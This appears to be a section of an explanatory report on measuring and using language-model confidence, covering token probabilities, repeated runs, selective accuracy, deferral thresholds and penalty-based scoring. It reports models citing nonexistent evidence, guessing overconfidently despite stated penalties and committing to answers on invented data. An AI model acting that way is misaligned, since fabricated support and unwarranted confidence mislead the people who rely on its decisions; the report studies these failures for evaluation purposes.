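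This is good evidence that stated confidence partly reflects something unrelated to correctness. It is weaker evidence that the unrelated part is a readiness to commit rather than a mistaken belief. The same model makes both judgments, so an error that makes it too sure of an answer in the first phase is likely to make it commit to that answer in the second. The token probabilities are also an imperfect measure of the evidence the model had. Under either interpretation, a high number in the "confidence" field may be a better predictor of whether the model will stand by a decision than of whether the decision is right.

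### Token probabilities and repeated answers

Token probabilities can replace a stated confidence score when the decision is one of a few fixed words. In the earlier example of constrained decoding, the model assigned 0.60 to "reject" and 0.40 to "approve" after the program had removed the other tokens, so its confidence in "reject" would be 0.60. Many commercial services do not provide these probabilities.

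An answer with more than one token needs a rule for combining the token probabilities. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses the geometric mean, which is the m-th root of the product of m token probabilities. For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, the product is 0.41 and the geometric mean is 0.74. *I-CALM* (2026) warns that such scores depend on the rule and on the answer's wording and length.

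In the four models Kumaran tested without step-by-step reasoning, token probabilities predicted correctness better (AUROC 0.62 to 0.80) than stated confidence did (0.51 to 0.68). In models that reason first, stated confidence did better in four of seven comparisons. Much of such a model's uncertainty lies in its reasoning, so the probability of the final answer token captures little of it.

The two signals can also be combined. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reads the probability of each digit that could follow "0." in the confidence field, then averages the midpoints of the ranges those digits cover, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives 9 a probability of 0.6, 8 a probability of 0.3 and 5 a probability of 0.1, the confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.88. This gives many more distinct values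 than the few round numbers models tend to write.

Another option, which needs no access to probabilities, is to run the same case several times and use the share of runs that give the most common decision as the measure of confidence. Suppose the refund model runs case 3 five times and answers "approve" three times and "reject" twice. Its agreement is 0.60, well below its stated confidence of 0.90.

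In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) compared this method with stated confidence in three open-weight reasoning models on 17 tasks. The table gives average AUROCs. "Both" is the simple average of agreement and stated confidence.

| Signal | Runs | Mathematics | Science | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
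| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |

Combining agreement and stated confidence over two runs did better than using either signal alone over eight. Agreement between two runs can only be 0.5 or 1, which leaves many ties that stated confidence breaks. The pattern did not hold on law questions, where agreement between two runs (AUROC 0.614) did better than stated confidence from one (0.574). The models were also small. AUROC does not show whether the combined score is calibrated, so an evaluator who wants a probability would still have to compare the score with accuracy on separate cases.

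Repeated runs multiply the compute needed, since a reasoning model has to work through the whole problem each time. They also cannot reveal a mistake the model makes consistently. If it wrongly approves case 3 in all five runs, its agreement is still 1.0.

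## Accuracy on the decisions a model keeps

An organisation that uses a model's decisions doesn't have to act on all of them. It can keep the confident ones and pass the rest to a person or a stronger model. Two figures describe the result:

coverage = decisions kept ÷ all cases

selective accuracy = correct decisions kept ÷ all decisions kept

The usual rule keeps a decision if its confidence reaches a threshold. The table shows this rule at six thresholds for the ten refund replies. Case 8 has no readable decision, so coverage cannot exceed 90%.

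| Lowest confidence kept | Cases kept | Selective accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1, 5 | 2/2 = 100% | 20% |
| 0.90 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 3/4 = 75% | 40% |
| 0.80 | 1 to 5 | 4/5 = 80% | 50% |
| 0.70 | 1 to 5, 7 | 5/6 = 83.3% | 60% |
| 0.60 | 1 to 7, 10 | 5/8 = 62.5% | 80% |
| 0.50 | all except 8 | 6/9 = 66.7% | 90% |

Selective accuracy can't be interpreted without coverage, because a model can reach 100% by keeping only a few easy cases. The 100% in the first row comes from decisions on only two of the ten customers and leaves the other eight for someone else to decide. The Wilson interval for two correct decisions out of two is 34.2% to 100%.

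A confidence threshold does not check the evidence either. Case 5 passes every threshold in the table, although it cites E9, which does not exist. At the strictest threshold, half of the kept replies cite nonexistent evidence. The shop could also require every cited item to be in the packet. With a threshold of 0.80, this would remove case 5 and lower selective accuracy from 80% to 75%, because the decision in case 5 was correct. The check still makes sense if the shop has to show customers the reasons for a decision.

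### The risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among kept decisions at each level of coverage. If confidence is informative, the error rate should fall as the system keeps fewer decisions. The curve for the refund replies is uneven because there are so few replies. The error rate is 16.7% at 60% coverage but 25% at 40%.

The area under the curve summarises all the thresholds in one number. Joining the six refund points with straight lines gives an area of 0.155 between 20% and 90% coverage. Dividing by the width of that range, 0.70, gives an average error rate of 22.2%. Keeping decisions at random would give 33.3% on average. A smaller area is better here, but Cacioli plots accuracy instead of error, so a larger area is better there. The area also depends on overall accuracy, so a model that makes few errors scores well even if its confidence is uninformative.

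The curves show that a bad confidence signal can lower accuracy on the decisions a system keeps. In Cacioli's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 92.7% at full coverage to 98.7% at 30%. DeepSeek-R1's confidence tended to be higher when it was wrong, and its accuracy fell from 85.3% at full coverage to 55.1% at 30% and 11.3% at 10%.

Tied confidence values can distort a curve. Refund cases 2 and 3 both have a confidence of 0.90, so no threshold gives exactly 30% coverage. A program that keeps only one of them as its third decision gets 3/3 if it picks case 2 and 2/3 if it picks case 3. Large datasets have this problem too, because models tend to output the same few round numbers. An evaluator can avoid it by plotting only the points that a threshold can reach.

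### A threshold fixed in advance

In *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor*, Nandakishore (2026) tested whether a threshold chosen on one set of decisions works as well on another. Laya Typed-Decisions is a small open-weight model that reads a case and returns only a probability for each permitted answer. The benchmark covers customer service, invoices, security incidents and the records of AI agents, and has 400 test cases with five questions each. Nandakishore declares no ties to the publishers of the model or the benchmark.

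The answer key comes from another language model, which answered each question three times, so "accuracy" means agreement with that model, whether or not it was right. Laya's answers matched the key on 76.7% of the decisions. According to the benchmark's publisher, a new answer from the model that produced the key matches it only 73.5% of the time, so Laya has probably learned some of that model's quirks.

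Before fitting anything, Nandakishore froze a plan that set:

- which 200 cases would serve to choose the threshold and which 200 would test it
- the measure of confidence, which was the highest probability Laya gave to any answer
- six ways to recalibrate the probabilities, and a rule for choosing one
- 12 candidate thresholds, and a target of at most 10% errors among kept decisions
- 24 statistical tests

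The rule was to take the lowest threshold that met the target on the first group of cases and send decisions below it to a stronger judge. Nandakishore had already run Laya on all 400 cases to check its published accuracy, so the plan's author knew some results when writing it, including that Laya was underconfident.

The procedure chose a threshold of 0.70:

| Cases | Coverage | Errors among kept decisions |
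|---|---|---|
| 200 used to choose the threshold | 64.4% | 9.2% |
| 200 used to test it | 67.2% | 14.0% |

The prediction that the error rate would stay within 10% failed. It failed again, more narrowly, after Nandakishore retrained the model and chose a new threshold on separate cases. The error rate rose from 8.7% to 10.3%. The chosen recalibration method also did not improve the probabilities on new cases for either version, contrary to prediction. Selecting by confidence did beat selecting at random, as predicted. On the test cases, accuracy was 86.0% for the kept decisions and 76.4% for all decisions.

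The effect of recalibration shows again why coverage matters. With Laya's original probabilities, a threshold of 0.70 kept only 18.8% of decisions, with 99.5% accuracy. After recalibration, the same threshold kept 67.2%, with 86.0% accuracy. Recalibration hardly changed the ranking of decisions, and the area under the risk-coverage curve was 0.0996 before and 0.0993 after. Accuracy fell mostly because the threshold now kept more decisions, so comparing the two accuracies without coverage would wrongly suggest that the model had become much worse.

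No stronger judge was available, so Nandakishore could only calculate an upper limit for the whole system:

system accuracy = coverage × selective accuracy + (1 − coverage) × accuracy of the second judge

With a perfect second judge, overall accuracy would be 0.672 × 0.860 + 0.328 × 1 = 90.6%. With a second judge that is right on 80% of the cases it receives, it would be 84.0%.

### Why the threshold missed its target

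The test cases were no harder than the first group. When Nandakishore ranked decisions by Laya's original confidence and kept 64.4% of them, the error rate was 14.3% on the first group and 12.7% on the second. The problem came from using the same 1,000 decisions to recalibrate the model and to choose the threshold. Isotonic regression, the chosen recalibration method, fits a series of steps to the data. It fitted the first group so closely that it moved many of that group's errors below the threshold, but it could not do the same for errors outside that group.

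Two alternatives came closer to the target. The first rescaled all the probabilities with a single number, which gave a threshold of 0.75, an error rate of 10.0% on the test cases and 59.8% coverage. The second kept isotonic regression but required the upper end of the error rate's confidence interval, not just the estimate, to be below 10%. This gave a threshold of 0.80, an error rate of 10.1% and 53.4% coverage. Nandakishore tried both after seeing the failure, so they need testing on new data. A safer design uses three separate sets of cases, one to recalibrate, one to choose the threshold and one to test it.

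A threshold that meets its target on average can still let through serious errors. Of the 177 security decisions that Laya's threshold kept, 26 (14.7%) were wrong. In one of them, Laya rated an incident's severity as 3, while all three answers used to set the key were 4. Laya's confidence was 1.0, so no threshold would have sent that case to another judge.

A threshold may also fail when the input changes. When Nandakishore deleted the message thread from customer service cases, accuracy fell from 80.0% to 33.2%, but average confidence fell by only 11 points. In a separate test, Laya judged 120 claims about invented documents and was right on 61.7%. None of the 12 thresholds brought the error rate down to 10% without discarding every decision.

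### Passing uncertain cases to a stronger judge

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested a complete system of this kind. JEV, a commercial service from TypeSafe, returns a probability for each permitted answer. The main task was to pick the better of two replies. The system kept JEV's verdict when JEV's confidence met a threshold and otherwise used GPT-6 Astra's, which cost 277 times as much per judgment. For the first two rows below, Li and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.9 using 96 other pairs. For the third, they used 100 labelled pairs from each of two new sources, which gave thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99.

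| Pairs tested | Kept from JEV | JEV alone | Both | GPT-6 alone | Cost relative to GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 75.2% | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 26.7% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 35.2% | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 66.8% |
| Two new sources (570) | 25.8% | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 75.5% |

The combined system can beat GPT-6 because the two judges make different mistakes. When JEV was weak, the system stayed accurate by keeping fewer of JEV's verdicts, so it saved less money. Errors that both judges make remain at any threshold.

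Li and colleagues also measured how often a threshold fails on new pairs. They repeatedly drew small samples, chose the threshold that kept the most verdicts while losing no more than two points of accuracy against GPT-6, and tested it on the remaining pairs. The system lost more than two points in 40% to 50% of draws. When they required the pessimistic end of the estimated loss to stay within two points, the system lost more than that in about 5% of draws with 96 labelled pairs. Nandakishore's second alternative uses the same idea.

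The acknowledgments list support from the US standards agency NIST and a Carnegie Mellon research centre, along with free API credits from OpenAI, which makes GPT-6. They list no support from TypeSafe, and Nandakishore describes the study as independent of that company.

### When declining pays

In these systems, a program decides which decisions to keep. In AusClinBench and many other tests, the model itself chooses whether to answer, so the scoring rule determines whether declining is worthwhile. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a decline earns 0 and an error costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is:

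p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. A model should therefore answer only if its chance of being right exceeds t.

For t = 0.75, each error subtracts 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right gains an average of 0.20 points by answering (0.80 − 0.20 × 3), while one with a 70% chance loses an average of 0.20 points (0.70 − 0.30 × 3 = −0.20). Under this rule, the refund replies score 6 − 3 × 3 = −3 if case 8 counts as a decline. If the program turned every decision with confidence below 0.75 into a decline, cases 1 to 5 would remain and the score would be 4 − 3 = 1.

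Ordinary accuracy has no penalty for wrong answers, so the confidence threshold t is 0 and answering raises the expected score whenever there is any chance of being right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this rewards guessing. They list widely used tests, such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro, that score multiple-choice accuracy and give no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating t and the penalty in each question's instructions, so that every developer knows the rule, and suggest t values of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. They give a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but the formula t/(1 − t) gives 3, and a penalty of 2 corresponds to t = 2/3.

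Partial credit for declining does not necessarily remove the incentive to guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites WildBench, which grades replies on a ten-point scale. WildBench's grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" scores lower than a fair answer with minor false statements.

A score that uses a single penalty for errors reflects only one use of a model. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) makes this point about training, where each fixed penalty gives a single trade-off between accuracy and coverage. In scoring, an evaluator can address this by reporting results at several penalties or the whole risk-coverage curve. A single penalty also treats all errors alike, although wrongly approving a refund and wrongly rejecting one may have very different costs.

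A scoring rule that rewards declining can favour a model that always declines. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, set a target of +42 for a score that subtracted the percentage of wrong actions from the percentage of right ones. Declining was right for 216 of the 288 questions, so a program that declined everything would have scored 75 − 25 = +50, above the target, and Aggarwal dropped the measure. Calculating the scores for "always decline" and "always answer" before a test would expose this problem.

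The argument about incentives does not show how much of the guessing comes from scoring. Scoring affects a model only if developers use the score to train or select it.

### Whether models decline when errors are costly

Stating the penalty in the prompt helps only if models respond to it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* tested ten models from 2025 on three sets of questions. The prompt stated a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer and let the model decline for a score of 0. With a penalty of 100, answering has a higher expected score than declining only if the chance of being right is above 100/101, or about 99%.

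The models kept answering almost everything as the penalty rose, and their stated confidence barely changed. Telling them to use that confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference. A program then applied the formula to each model's stated confidence to decide when to decline. The table shows results on HLE, a very hard test, averaged over penalties of 10 or more, with scores scaled to be comparable across penalties.

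| Model | Choices that fit its stated confidence | Score, model chooses | Score, program chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.3% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5 mini | 25.6% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5 nano | 19.2% | −0.688 | −0.004 |

The program improved the score of all ten models, so their stated confidence contained useful information that they had not used. But every score stayed below zero, the score for declining every question, because the models were too overconfident for the formula to prevent all the losses. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, had an average stated confidence of 88.8% and an expected calibration error of 0.499.

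A model's stated confidence may differ from the estimate that guides its choice, so a mismatch between confidence and choice does not prove that the model failed to use its own uncertainty estimate. The negative scores hold either way, because they are calculated from the models' answers. Evaluators should ask for both a decision and a confidence every time and have a program apply the threshold, so that the same replies can be scored at any penalty without running the model again.

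### Committing on invented evidence

Aggarwal tested whether market indicators affect how often models decline to answer. The study gave twelve models questions that nobody can reliably answer, such as whether an asset's price would be higher ten trading days later. The models could give a probability, search the web or decline, and any answer with a probability counted as a commitment. On 40 such questions, the models committed 6.5% of the time when given only the question, and 54.0% when also given a panel of market indicators.

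A second experiment tested whether the information in the panel caused the increase. It used 24 events and three kinds of panel:

| Evidence shown | Commitments |
|---|---|
| Short panel with real data | 24.5% |
| Full panel with real data | 37.6% |
| Full panel with every number invented | 36.8% |

The invented numbers came from other dates and were consistent with each other, so the models could not detect the change. The difference between the two full panels was −0.8 points, with a 90% interval from −4.5 to +2.7. The baseline, which Aggarwal sometimes describes as having no panel, included a price and a few indicators, so this experiment measures the effect of a longer panel.

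The averages hide large differences between models. Three Claude models account for most of the increase. Together they committed on 1.4% of the short panels and 40.3% of both full ones. Three other models committed nearly every time, whichever panel they saw, and four never did. One of those four, Qwen3.7-plus, gave unreadable replies 75% of the time, and the scorer counted these as not committing, so most of its recorded non-commitments were parse failures.

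"Commitment" here also includes probabilities close to 50%. With the full panel in the first experiment, most commitments were of this kind, and only 7.5% of replies gave a probability at least 15 points away from 50%. The prompt also set no penalty for being wrong, so a model had little reason to decline. Still, the answers had no predictive value. Their Brier score was 0.281, worse than the 0.250 for always stating 50%.

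The models could identify unpredictable questions when asked. With the full panel, they classified questions as unpredictable 90% of the time when instructed to judge predictability first. This instruction cut commitments from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an instruction of the same length to be thorough cut them only to 47.6%. The models also answered nearly every question that could be settled from the panel, almost always correctly, so they had not misread the data.

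An evaluator could run a similar test on the refund cases by filling a packet with plausible documents that do not settle the request. The right decision would be "insufficient", as in case 6. If a model answers "insufficient" for a short packet but approves or rejects the request when the packet is longer, it is responding to the amount of evidence rather than to what the evidence establishes.
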